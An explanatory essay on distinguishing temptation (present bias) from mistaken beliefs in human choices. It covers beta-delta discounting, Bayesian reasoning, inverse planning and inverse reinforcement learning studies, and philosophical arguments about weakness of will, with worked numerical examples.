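# Telling temptation from mistaken belief in what people choose

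## How the same choice can come from temptation or from a mistaken belief

People often plan one thing and do another. They resolve to save and then spend, or they promise themselves an early night and go to bed at one. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and for about thirty years they have mostly explained it by temptation: people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so they act against a ranking they made earlier with the same information. A simpler possibility is that the person planned on a mistaken belief about the future and changed course when it proved wrong. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to help, and for the economists and computer scientists who try to infer from people's choices what those people value.

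Suppose that on Monday Ana plans to go to the gym on Friday, but when Friday comes she skips it. Going would have taken effort on Friday and brought her a benefit worth 10 units of well-being, all of it after Friday. She could have skipped the visit because of temptation or because of a mistaken belief.

| | Tempted Ana | Mistaken Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Weight she gives to anything later than now | 0.7 | 1 |
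| Effort she expects on Monday | 8 | 8 |
| Effort she meets on Friday | 8 | 11 |
| Value of going, seen from Monday | 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Value of going, seen from Friday | 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 | 10 − 11 = −1 |
| Value of going with the true effort and no temptation | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 11 = −1 |

Tempted Ana knows on Monday exactly how hard Friday will be. Mistaken Ana has no trouble with temptation, but she does not foresee how tired a week of work will leave her. Both plan to go, find on Friday that going has a value of −1, and stay at home. But the visit was worth making only for tempted Ana.

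So the two Anas need different kinds of help. Suppose a friend makes Ana promise to pay a forfeit worth 2 if she skips. On Friday going still has a value of −1 and skipping now has a value of −2, so either Ana goes. Tempted Ana ends up 2 better off than if she had stayed at home, while mistaken Ana ends up 1 worse off. The friend sees only that she went, and would count both cases as successes. Telling mistaken Ana on Monday how her Fridays usually go would have helped her, but it would do nothing for tempted Ana, whose estimate is already right. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) make the corresponding point about policy in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* Economists usually advise procrastinators to bind themselves in advance, but that advice is incomplete if some of those people have underestimated how hard it is to quit smoking or overestimated what they will earn.

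### The beta-delta model

The formal study of temptation began by setting mistaken belief aside. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a consumer who chose the best spending plan for several years would keep to it when free to reconsider, assuming that every expectation about later desires and means came true. The consumer generally would not, because the weight people put on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes. The consumer would keep to the plan only if each extra day of delay cut the weight by the same proportion, because then Friday and Saturday would have the same relative weight whether the consumer compared them on Monday or on Friday.

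Most later work uses a formula with two parameters, which Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), took over from a 1968 model of how generations care about one another. If u is the well-being a person experiences in each period, the person in period t tries to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Delta (δ) represents ordinary patience, a constant discount for each period of waiting. Beta (β) reduces the weight of everything later than now by the same factor, however far off it is. A beta of 1 gives the standard economic model, and a beta below 1 means the person has present bias, the technical name for temptation as used here. For tempted Ana, beta is 0.7 and delta is 1, so the weights run 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and so on. On Monday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so both are multiplied by 0.7 and beta doesn't affect whether going looks worthwhile.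 On Friday, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit of 10 still counts as only 7. Temptation therefore changes Ana's plan only when the effort is between 7 and 10. Below 7 she goes anyway, and above 10 she would never have planned to go.

Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal. If beta were 1 and delta below 1, Monday's value of going would be Friday's value discounted by four days, so it would have the same sign. Delta must also be close to 1 over a few days. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate in *Present Bias* that someone who cared just 1 percent more about today than tomorrow, at a constant rate, would give well-being a year away a weight of 0.026, and nobody cares about forty times as much about now as about next year. Setting delta to 1 is therefore harmless in a story that runs from Monday to Friday.

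Calling the visit worthwhile for tempted Ana means siding with her Monday self against her Friday self. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin take the long-run view as the natural standard for such judgements: "what you would wish now (if you were fully informed)" about your later conduct. In the formula, this means setting beta to 1. Requiring full information also removes mistaken belief from the standard, and a fully informed mistaken Ana would not have wished to go. Strotz was more doubtful, describing a person over time as a series of individuals and arguing that respect for the consumer's own choice loses its meaning when they disagree. Even so, Strotz would trust a person to weigh one distant year against another. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede in the 2015 article that economists still have no agreed criterion, but they report that the main candidates often give the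 same verdict. The long-run standard seems reasonable for gym visits. It is less convincing where Friday's self has learned something that Monday's self did not know, and whether she has is the question in dispute.

### Naive and aware people

If Ana is tempted, she may or may not foresee how she will behave on Friday. Breig and colleagues, like most economists, write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the beta a person believes they will have in future. A naive person has a β̂ of 1 and expects to behave well from tomorrow on. An aware person, whom economists call sophisticated, has a β̂ equal to their true beta. Most people presumably fall in between.

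Awareness of their own present bias changes what people do even when it doesn't change what they want. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the report earns the same reward whenever it is done. Beta is one half, so a future loss feels half as large as a present one. A person without present bias writes on the first Saturday and loses only 3. A naive person compares missing 3 now with missing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and puts the report off. They do the same on the second Saturday, comparing 5 with 4, and on the third, comparing 8 with 6.5, so they miss the best film. An aware person knows that on the third Saturday they would put the report off to the fourth. On the second Saturday they therefore compare losing 5 now with losing 13 later,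 which feels like 6.5, and write the report that day.

Awareness does not always help. If the same people get a coupon for just one of the four films, the pleasure is immediate, and the naive person waits until the third week to see the film worth 8. The aware person foresees giving in during the third week, so expects to give in during the second, and therefore sees the film worth 3 in the first.

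People who know they will be tempted can also avoid changing their minds. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins considers two people whose beta and delta are both 0.95. Each is offered $100 next week or $110 the week after, with a chance to reconsider. The naive one picks the $110 and switches to the $100 a week later. The aware one foresees the switch and picks the $100 from the start. Both have the same preferences and are equally tempted, but only the naive one changes their mind. O'Donoghue and Rabin would object to using money in this example, since present bias concerns when people experience things, not when they receive money, but the arithmetic is the same for effort.

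### Three kinds of false belief

"False belief" covers several situations that leave different traces.

Ana may still hold the mistaken belief when she acts. If she thinks all week that exercise will damage a knee that is in fact sound, she neither plans to go nor goes. There is no preference reversal, because she doesn't choose one thing in advance and the other when the moment comes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) has a similar case, in which a simulated walker may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. A reversal can still happen if the error arrives late, for example if Ana reads an alarming and wrong article about knees on Thursday. She planned to go but skips, even though her beta is 1 and going would have been worth it. Her behavior looks like that of both earlier Anas, but she needs the error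 corrected on Friday.

The facts may instead correct the belief before she acts, as they do for mistaken Ana. This is the case that most closely imitates temptation, and the model in Breig and colleagues shows how exact the imitation can be. A person has ten tasks to divide between two evenings. Other demands on their time also land on each evening, and the cost of an evening is the square of its total load. Asked well in advance, and expecting equal demands on both evenings, the person splits the tasks five and five. Asked again on the first evening, they choose to do

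(β × (10 + demands expected on the second evening) − demands met on the first) ÷ (1 + β)

Suppose the person expects demands of 2 on each evening. If they are right about the first evening and their beta is 0.75, the formula gives (0.75 × 12 − 2) ÷ 1.75 = 4. If their beta is 1 but the first evening brings demands of 4, it gives (12 − 4) ÷ 2 = 4. The person puts off one task in both cases, so an observer who records only the two choices gets the same numbers, 5 and 4, each time.

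Finally, the belief may be about Ana's own self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin define naive people as having the same preferences as aware people but wrong perceptions of their own future behaviour. A naive tempted person therefore has both a present bias and a false belief about it, so temptation and mistake can overlap. This person is wrong about their own future conduct, whereas mistaken Ana is wrong about the circumstances of Friday. Where the rest of the discussion contrasts temptation with false belief, it means a false belief about circumstances unless the text says otherwise.

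A person can be both tempted and mistaken, and then it may make little sense to ask which caused the choice. Suppose Ana has a beta of 0.9 and expects an effort of 8, but the effort turns out to be 9.5. She would have gone if the effort had been 8, since 9 exceeds 8, or if her beta had been 1, since 10 exceeds 9.5. With both problems, the value of going on Friday is 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so she stays at home.

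In *Overestimating Self-Control* (2004), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier examined the records of health-club members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70. These members came 4.8 times a month on average and paid over $17 per expected visit, although the clubs also sold single visits at $10. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour the explanation that members were tempted and overrated their future patience. Their leading alternatives include that members overestimated their future efficiency and that salespeople pressured them. A member who wrongly expects to have free evenings will buy the same contract as one who wrongly expects to have willpower, and both will use it equally little.

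Bad luck can also produce a reversal. Suppose Ana knows that a Friday visit takes 7 units of effort three times in four and 11 the fourth time, an average of 8. She plans to go, finds that this visit takes 11, and skips it. She had no false belief and did not give in to temptation. Economists use the term "taste shock" for a change like this in what a person wants, when it comes from circumstances such as hunger or fatigue. *Time Preferences* (Dean, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of someone who has just had a salad, and so wants a burger today and a salad next week. One skipped Friday is not enough to distinguish bad luck from a mistaken belief. Over many Fridays, the average effort would exceed Ana's expectation if she were mistaken, but not if she were only unlucky.

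### Wanting, predicting and doing

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together what a person wants their future self to do, what they predict it will do, and what it does. The word "plan" blurs wanting and predicting. For Ana the possibilities look like this:

| | Wants on Monday | Predicts on Monday | Does on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted and naive | Go | Go | Skip |
| Tempted and aware | Go | Skip | Skip |
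| Mistaken about the effort, corrected by Friday | Go | Go | Skip |
| Mistaken about her knee all week | Skip | Skip | Skip |

If Ana wants to go but predicts that she will not, she probably foresees temptation, unless she foresees an outside obstacle such as a late meeting. This gap between wanting and predicting also gives people who are aware of their temptation a reason to use commitment devices, which restrict or penalise their own later choices. If Ana repeatedly predicts that she will go and then does not, she has some mistaken belief. The gap between her predictions and her behaviour does not by itself show whether that belief is about Fridays or about herself, and the naive row and the corrected row are identical.

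The evidence suggests that most tempted people are unaware of their temptation, so their choices lack the signs of awareness that would help distinguish it from mistaken belief. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks and at various wages, how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They also compared participants' predictions with the immediate work they later chose. People wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date, which gives an estimated beta of 0.83, where 1 means no present bias. The individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their own present bias, so they expected to have a beta of roughly 0.97 or 0.98, close to complete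 naivety. Participants who underestimated how busy the coming week would be would also have predicted more work than they did, so this estimate of their awareness depends on how far such errors can be ruled out.

### When an observation separates the two causes

An observation counts as evidence for temptation over false belief to the extent that temptation makes it more probable than false belief does. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, puts it to work in one multiplication:

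odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if Ana was tempted ÷ its probability if she was mistaken)

Evans and colleagues apply the same rule to whole families of simulated agents. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose an observer initially thinks the two Anas are equally likely.

- Ana plans to go and then skips, which has a probability of 0.9 on either account: 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 1. The odds stay even, and the probability of temptation stays at 50 percent.
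- The next Monday Ana plans a Friday visit again, with a probability of 0.8 if she is tempted and naive and 0.2 if she was mistaken and has learned from it: 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 4. The odds are now four to one, and the probability of temptation is 80 percent.

When the ratio is 1, repetition does not help. An observer who starts out 80 percent sure of temptation is still 80 percent sure after fifty skipped Fridays. That is a hazard in a field with a favourite explanation. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did as much as anyone to make present bias the favourite, warned in 2015 that economists were sometimes blaming it for behaviour with other causes. Repetition does help when each observation is a weak clue. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of only 1.2, together multiply the odds by about six. Economists use the term "identification" for the question of whether the available kind of data,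 even in unlimited quantity, could single out one explanation.

The ratio always depends on further assumptions about the person. The 0.2 above is based on the assumption that mistaken Ana needs only one bad Friday to learn what Fridays are like. If she puts it down to an unusual week, she will plan to go again, just as tempted Ana does, and the ratio drops back towards 1.

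## The view that actions can reveal which cause was at work

Whether a skipped Friday is evidence of temptation depends on what one assumes tempted and mistaken people do. The most ambitious response is to turn those assumptions into a model of how a person plans, one that gives a probability for every action. The model is then used to work backwards from what the person did to the combination of wants, beliefs and weaknesses that would most probably have produced it. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and machine learning researchers call a close relative of it inverse reinforcement learning. Defenders of inverse planning can accept that temptation and false belief sometimes lead to the same choice, but they expect the two to lead to different ones somewhere in a longer record, for instance in which road a person takes or what they do when an option disappears.

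The standard version of the method allows for neither temptation nor mistaken belief. It assumes that people take the best available action, apart from random slips. Random slips do not explain an error that recurs every day very well, so the method tends to count the error as a preference. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes daily, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. In their 2016 paper, they instead infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from the same actions.

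### Two walks to lunch

The test case is a map on which someone walks, square by square, to get lunch. It has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut shops, one slightly nearer the starting point than the other. The shortest route to the cafe passes the farther donut shop, while a longer route avoids that shop and passes the noodle shop.

Alice sets off on the shortest route to a cafe but stops on the way and eats at a donut shop, although there was another donut shop closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route and eats at the cafe. Both walks look inefficient. If the two donut shops are equally good, Alice should have gone to the nearer one or continued to the cafe, and Beth walked several steps more than she needed to.

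Temptation can explain both walks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 19, and the turn toward the farther donut shop comes after five moves.

| | Moves from the start | Value seen from the start | Moves from the turning | Value seen from the turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | – | – |
| Further donut shop | 6 | 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 | 1 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
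| Cafe, short way | 8 | 19 ÷ 9 = 2.11 | 3 | 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 |
| Cafe, long way | 10 | 19 ÷ 11 = 1.73 | – | – |

The divisions come from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d moves away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k sets the strength of the discounting and is 1 here. Beta reduces all later rewards by the same factor, whereas this curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The effect is similar. As the walker gets close, the donut gains value faster than the cafe does, and at the turning the donut is worth more.

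Alice and Beth have the same preferences and the same k, but at the start they predict their choice at the turning differently. Alice is naive and judges that choice by the current delays, so she compares 1.43 for the donut with 2.11 for the cafe and expects to walk on. Beth is aware and judges it by the delays she will face at the turning. She compares 5 with 4.75 and foresees that she will give in. She therefore expects the short way to lead to a donut, which is worth 1.43 to her at the start. The nearer donut shop is worth 1.67 and the cafe by the long way 1.73, so she takes the long way. Without the long way, she would go to the nearer donut shop, unless she liked the cafe enough to know that she would resist.

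The formal model does this with a single recursion:

expected utility of an action at delay d = utility of the action ÷ (1 + kd) + expected utility of the next action at delay d + 1

A naive agent predicts the next action by continuing to count the delay from the present, while an aware agent resets the delay to zero. Each restaurant in the original also has two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

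People do not always take the action they rate highest, so the model adds noise through a rule known as softmax:

probability of an action ∝ e^(α × its expected utility)

When α is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best action. At the turning, Alice has a 56 percent chance of going for the donut if α is 1 and a 92 percent chance if α is 10. Noise is also a rival explanation for any walk, because if α is low enough, Alice may simply have wandered.

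The model treats beliefs as probabilities. A walker might start 90 percent sure that the noodle shop is open, then revise that probability by Bayes' rule on seeing the door. At each step, they choose the action with the best average result across the possibilities they still consider. The model can therefore represent someone who plans sensibly on false information.

A hypothetical person in the model therefore has five parts: what they value, what they believe at the outset, their type (no discounting, naive or aware), their k and their α. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave every value within a fixed range the same initial probability, calculated how likely each combination was to produce the observed walk, and applied Bayes' rule:

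P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The result is a joint distribution, which assigns probability to whole combinations rather than to each part separately. Alice's walk, for instance, implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, but not much more. With the numbers above, the cafe must be worth between 15 and 20. If it were worth less than 15, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 20, she would have walked past the further one.

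### The closed noodle shop

A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. She may have headed for the noodle shop thinking it was open, and gone on to the cafe only when she found the shop closed.

A joint calculation handles this well because the belief and the preference depend on each other. Beth's route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it shows nothing about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed. A method that fixed her beliefs first and estimated her tastes afterwards would not account for this dependence.

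Both explanations still fit the single walk. But their predictions about other walks differ, and I think this difference is the strongest part of the case for inferring causes from actions.

An observer who watched Beth on enough varied outings could tell, without asking her, whether she takes the long way to avoid donuts or to get noodles. If she wants noodles, she will take the short way once she knows the noodle shop has shut for good. If she is avoiding donuts, she will keep making the detour after that closure, but will take the short way once she knows the further donut shop has closed.

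### How people read the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants saw one of the two walks. They had watched the walker go efficiently to the cafe on two earlier outings, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's. They gave lower ratings to a wish for variety and to a simple liking for donuts or long walks. This shows that people find temptation a natural explanation, but it hardly tests that explanation against false belief, because the instructions had ruled false belief out.

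In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier outings, had no assurance that the walker was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. They gave 31 explanations for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, in which the noodle shop was now closed. Some described a temptation "too much to fight", but more attributed Alice's walk to not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or to liking the further one better. False belief and preference also ranked above temptation for Beth's walk. The model's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the participants'.

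Temptation scored low in the model because it produces the observed behaviour only within a narrow range of utilities. Suppose an observer thinks the cafe could be worth anything from 0 to 40. With k at 1, a naive Alice takes her walk only if the value lies between 15 and 20, an eighth of the range. An aware Beth makes her detour only between about 18.3 and 20, a twenty-fourth of it. Below that she settles for the nearer donut shop, and above it she trusts herself to walk past the further one. Someone who wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open will set off towards it however strongly they prefer noodles, so mistaken belief requires less of a coincidence and gets more weight under Bayes' rule.

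The low score reflects how little the observers knew, so it does not mean that temptation is rare. In the first experiment, the observers knew the walker's tastes and knew that the walker was well informed, and the same routes pointed to temptation.

In the third experiment, 50 participants watched one person on three outings. The person ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by Beth's detour. Counting meals would suggest a preference for donuts, yet 54 percent of participants inferred a preference for the cafe, and the model assigned that preference a probability of 59 percent. With a margin of 7 points either way, participants could have been evenly split, but that would still differ from the preference for donuts suggested by the meal count. A version of the model without temptation favoured donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

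All three experiments measure agreement with human intuition rather than accuracy, because the walkers were figures on a map with no actual wants or beliefs to check the answers against. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman assumed that people are good at understanding one another in simple, familiar settings, and they called finding a better standard a priority for later work. If people are too quick to attribute weak will to others, a model that matches their judgments will have the same bias.

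### Nine days of waiting

Leaving temptation out of the model can cause more than a slight error in the estimate. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans imagine another Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 on whichever day she does it, and it brings a later reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She puts the work off until the ninth day.

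A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a model that allows only rational choice plus random noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very high probability that Alice did not care about the task, meaning that the reward was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate jumped back because only heavy noise could account for the whole sequence, so after nine days of observation it was roughly where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never gave a high probability that she did not care.

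Alice can care about a task and still put it off. Suppose the reward is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow, seen from today, is worth −1 ÷ 2 + 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.33, so a naive Alice waits, and she makes the same comparison every morning. The ninth day is her last chance, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Anyone who relied on the first model on day six would have advised her to drop the task, even though the reward was always two and a half times the effort.

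But neither model includes false beliefs about circumstances. Someone with no present bias who keeps expecting the next day to be quieter could also wait eight days and work on the ninth. The essay treats false beliefs in separate examples. In one, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and under a model that assumes full knowledge, the trip implies that they wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug widely known not to work. They may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

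Steinhardt and Evans also warn against choosing between models by how well they predict. If a person does something boring for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a model in which they enjoy the boring activity is right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong may do worse.

### What unlimited data could settle

Economists have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices, using a method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this method and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at the same softmax formula in different ways. In the economists' version, people make no mistakes in choosing, and their choices only look random because they respond to things the observer cannot see, such as how tired they are. On that reading, part of the noise in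 the restaurant model may be taste shocks. The method also works at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, though improving recommendations does not require knowing why a driver took a bad road.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) conclude in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choice data can help single out present bias, but only with further assumptions. Without them, for any beta and delta there is some set of utilities that reproduces the choices exactly. If the analyst can find two circumstances that change what a choice leads to later without changing how attractive it is now, these usually narrow the candidates to a finite number of pairs of beta and delta.

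In practice, the data give a quite precise estimate of the product of beta and delta but poor estimates of each one, because the two parameters are nearly interchangeable in the equations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the discounting is temptation and how much is ordinary impatience. The proof also assumes that people have correct expectations and foresee their own present bias. That excludes mistaken Ana, and most tempted people too if they are as naive as the transcription experiment suggests. Abbring and colleagues themselves recommend building on preference reversals and the demand for commitment instead.

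A further limit applies even when the analyst has the right model of the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising is 30. With the discount parameter k at 1, the whole plan looks worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 beforehand. Once the person has joined, exercising looks worth −16 + 15 = −1, so a naive person joins and then goes home without exercising.

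Their numbers make it easy to construct a second naive person who behaves identically. This person enjoys joining, which is worth 1, finds exercise mildly unpleasant, at −1, and gets no benefit from it. The first person acts on the same two values, so at any level of noise the two join and exercise with the same probabilities. Yet with beta-style temptation removed, exercise is worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second, so the first needs help getting to the gym and the second should stay at home.

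Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any setting with a fixed end. In those settings, even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter does not reveal what that person would choose if they discounted at a constant rate. That choice is close to the long-run standard economists use to judge what a tempted person really wants.

The result concerns behaviour in one setting at a time, so a defender of inverse planning can reply that an analyst can tell people apart by observing them in varied situations, even when one situation is not enough. If the benefit of exercise came immediately, for example, the first gym member would exercise and the second would not. How well this works depends on how much the analyst may assume about the way people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann have a theorem for the case where the analyst may assume nothing.

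*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines whether the bias itself can be learned from data. Its simulated walkers include naive and aware discounters, which a smaller, nearer reward can draw off course. The paper grants that using knowledge of the biases would be better if anyone had a complete list of them.

### Recovering false beliefs from behaviour

More recent work has focused on errors of belief, attention and planning, mostly using simulated agents whose true settings the researchers know. This avoids relying on human intuition, but it means testing the method on agents that fit its assumptions.

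*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as if some of the objects on the road were not there. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice will steer across it because their plan treats the road as dry. From the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones well, but it did less well with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to it whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their routes.

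They also tested whether a preference could produce the same behavior as the error. In one scenario they added a possible liking for ice to a standard model, along with adjustable noise and discounting, and fitted it to the routes of a driver who ignored ice. The fitted driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. This is useful evidence for the view because the mistake left a pattern that the available preferences could not reproduce. But Banerjee and colleagues picked the scenario to show that this can happen, so we cannot infer from it how often it does. The method also worked in ten recorded traffic scenes, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. In every case the researchers supplied the driver's true goals, and they have not yet tried the method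 on human drivers.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply joint inference to language models playing three games about shared resources. They estimate how much weight each model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, together with flaws such as heavy discounting, looking only one step ahead and repeating the last move. Allowing for the flaws improved predictions of unseen choices, and a fit from one game had some predictive value in the others. Each model was instructed to adopt one of 24 sets of priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly matched those instructions. This comparison is a firmer check than asking onlookers, although a model may not adopt the priorities it is given.

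Among work on mistaken belief, *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) is the closest successor to the restaurant model. It starts from the observation that people who search several unlikely places for a phone may be acting sensibly on a faulty memory. In its simulation, a walker begins in a corridor, can look into a room below to see an object, and must then go to whichever of two exits has the same object. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object has a fixed chance of being forgotten, and the walker's planning takes this chance into account.

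Different rates of forgetting produce recognisably different walks. With perfect memory, the walker looks once and goes to the right exit. With a 40 percent chance of forgetting at each step, it looks several times before heading for an exit. At 70 percent, it often forgets on the way and goes back to look again, and at 100 percent, it skips the room and guesses.

The algorithm infers the walker's rate of forgetting while the walker is still moving. It keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each one, a set of possible current memories. After every move it updates the memories, works out what the walker would believe and do under each, and gives more weight to the rates under which the actual move was likely. For a walker with a true rate of 0.4, the estimates stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because both rates produce similar moves, and then settled on 0.4. Averaged over all the rates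 tested, the error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps and by 95 percent after 78.

Zhu and colleagues then added an assistant that could do nothing, remind the walker of what it had seen for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. Trained on simulated walkers, the assistant seldom interrupted those with good memories. It gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful walkers, and told the most forgetful where to go because they would have forgotten a reminder at once. It worked out which kind of help each walker needed from movements alone, which shows how inverse planning could be useful in practice.

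The algorithm could do this because it was given the layout, the walker's goal and the form of the forgetting, and had to infer only the rate. Temptation was not among the possible causes, so if a walker had kept returning to the lower room because it was pleasant, the algorithm would have had to attribute the visits to poor memory or noise.

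## The view that much apparent temptation is mistaken or revised belief

The forgetful walker kept turning back, but its moves made sense given what it could remember. Some philosophers and psychologists explain much of what people call temptation in the same way. They think someone who abandons a diet or dips into their savings is doing what seems best at the time, and that their estimate of the options has changed since they made the plan. The new estimate may be wrong, or it may be a reasonable response to something they have learned.

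### Socrates on near and far goods

The oldest version of the argument is in Plato's *Protagoras* (352–358). Socrates observes that most people think someone can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He sets out to show that this description makes no sense.

Socrates starts from why people call some pleasures bad. They object to overeating because of the illness that follows, not the enjoyment, and they call painful medical treatment good because it brings health. By their own standard, then, the better option is the one with the best balance of pleasure over pain, both immediate and later. Being overcome by pleasure would mean knowingly taking the smaller good because something good overcame them, which Socrates finds ridiculous. He rejects the objection that immediate pleasure is different from later pleasure, arguing that the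 two can differ only in amount, so a competent person would weigh both on the same scale.

Socrates explains why people choose the smaller good by comparing judgments of pleasure to judgments of size. Things of the same size look larger from nearby than from far away, and a skill of measurement corrects the impression. A similar skill would correct choices between near and distant pleasures, so Socrates concludes that people who seem to be overcome by pleasure are ignorant of how much each option is worth.

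Economists who study present bias start from the same observation about distance. In the beta-delta model, tempted Ana knows on Friday that the later benefit is 10 but counts it as only 7. On Socrates' account, she thinks it is 7. Both versions of Ana go to the gym when the effort is below 7 and stay at home when it is above, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of her visits. But they should respond differently if a friend helps her measure the costs and benefits on Friday. An Ana who had misjudged the benefit would go, while an Ana who cared less about it could agree with every figure and stay at home.

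The standard objection to Socrates is that people like this second Ana are familiar. Smokers, for example, say while smoking that they ought not to be. Philosophers call such behaviour akrasia. Richard Holton notes in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that they have traditionally equated it with weakness of will and puzzled over how anyone can intentionally do one thing while believing a better option is available. Socrates has to deny that this happens and explain away what the smokers say. Aristotle offered one way to do so, comparing people in the grip of passion to drunks who recite verses without understanding them. Some smokers may be like that. But if we assume that nobody who says such things really believes them, no report could count against Socrates' view.

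### Giving up on a wait

The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable (2013) argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* that people with stable preferences and accurate judgements can pursue a larger, later reward and then abandon it for a smaller one that was available all along. This can happen because people often do not know when a future reward will arrive, and the time they have already waited is evidence about how much longer they will have to wait.

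What that evidence implies depends on how the possible delays are distributed. Someone who knows that a delay is exactly 10 minutes has less left to wait with every minute. Other delays are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are short but a few are very long, as with replies to emails. A standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a shape of 2 and a shortest delay of 1 minute, the probability that the delay exceeds t minutes is 1/t². For someone who has already waited t minutes, the probability that it exceeds some longer time s is therefore t²/s². Adding this up over all later times gives the expected further wait:

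∫ (t² ÷ s²) ds, from s = t to infinity, = t

Once the first minute has passed, a person who has waited t minutes should expect to wait t more.

| Minutes waited so far | Expected further wait, fixed delay | Expected further wait, Pareto delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose the larger reward is worth 10, the smaller one is worth 6 and each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 2. Under the Pareto delay, a larger reward that has not arrived after t minutes arrives at a rate of 2/t per minute, and it is worth 4 more than the smaller one. After two minutes, the expected gain from waiting is 1 × 4 = 4 per minute, which exceeds the loss of 2. After eight minutes, the expected gain is only 0.25 × 4 = 1. The gain equals the loss at four minutes, so the best plan is to wait until then and take the smaller reward if the larger one has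 not arrived. This plan is worth 6.25 on average, slightly more than taking the 6 at once. Someone who follows it has no present bias and never changes their plan, but an observer who saw them start waiting and then quit could easily record a preference reversal.

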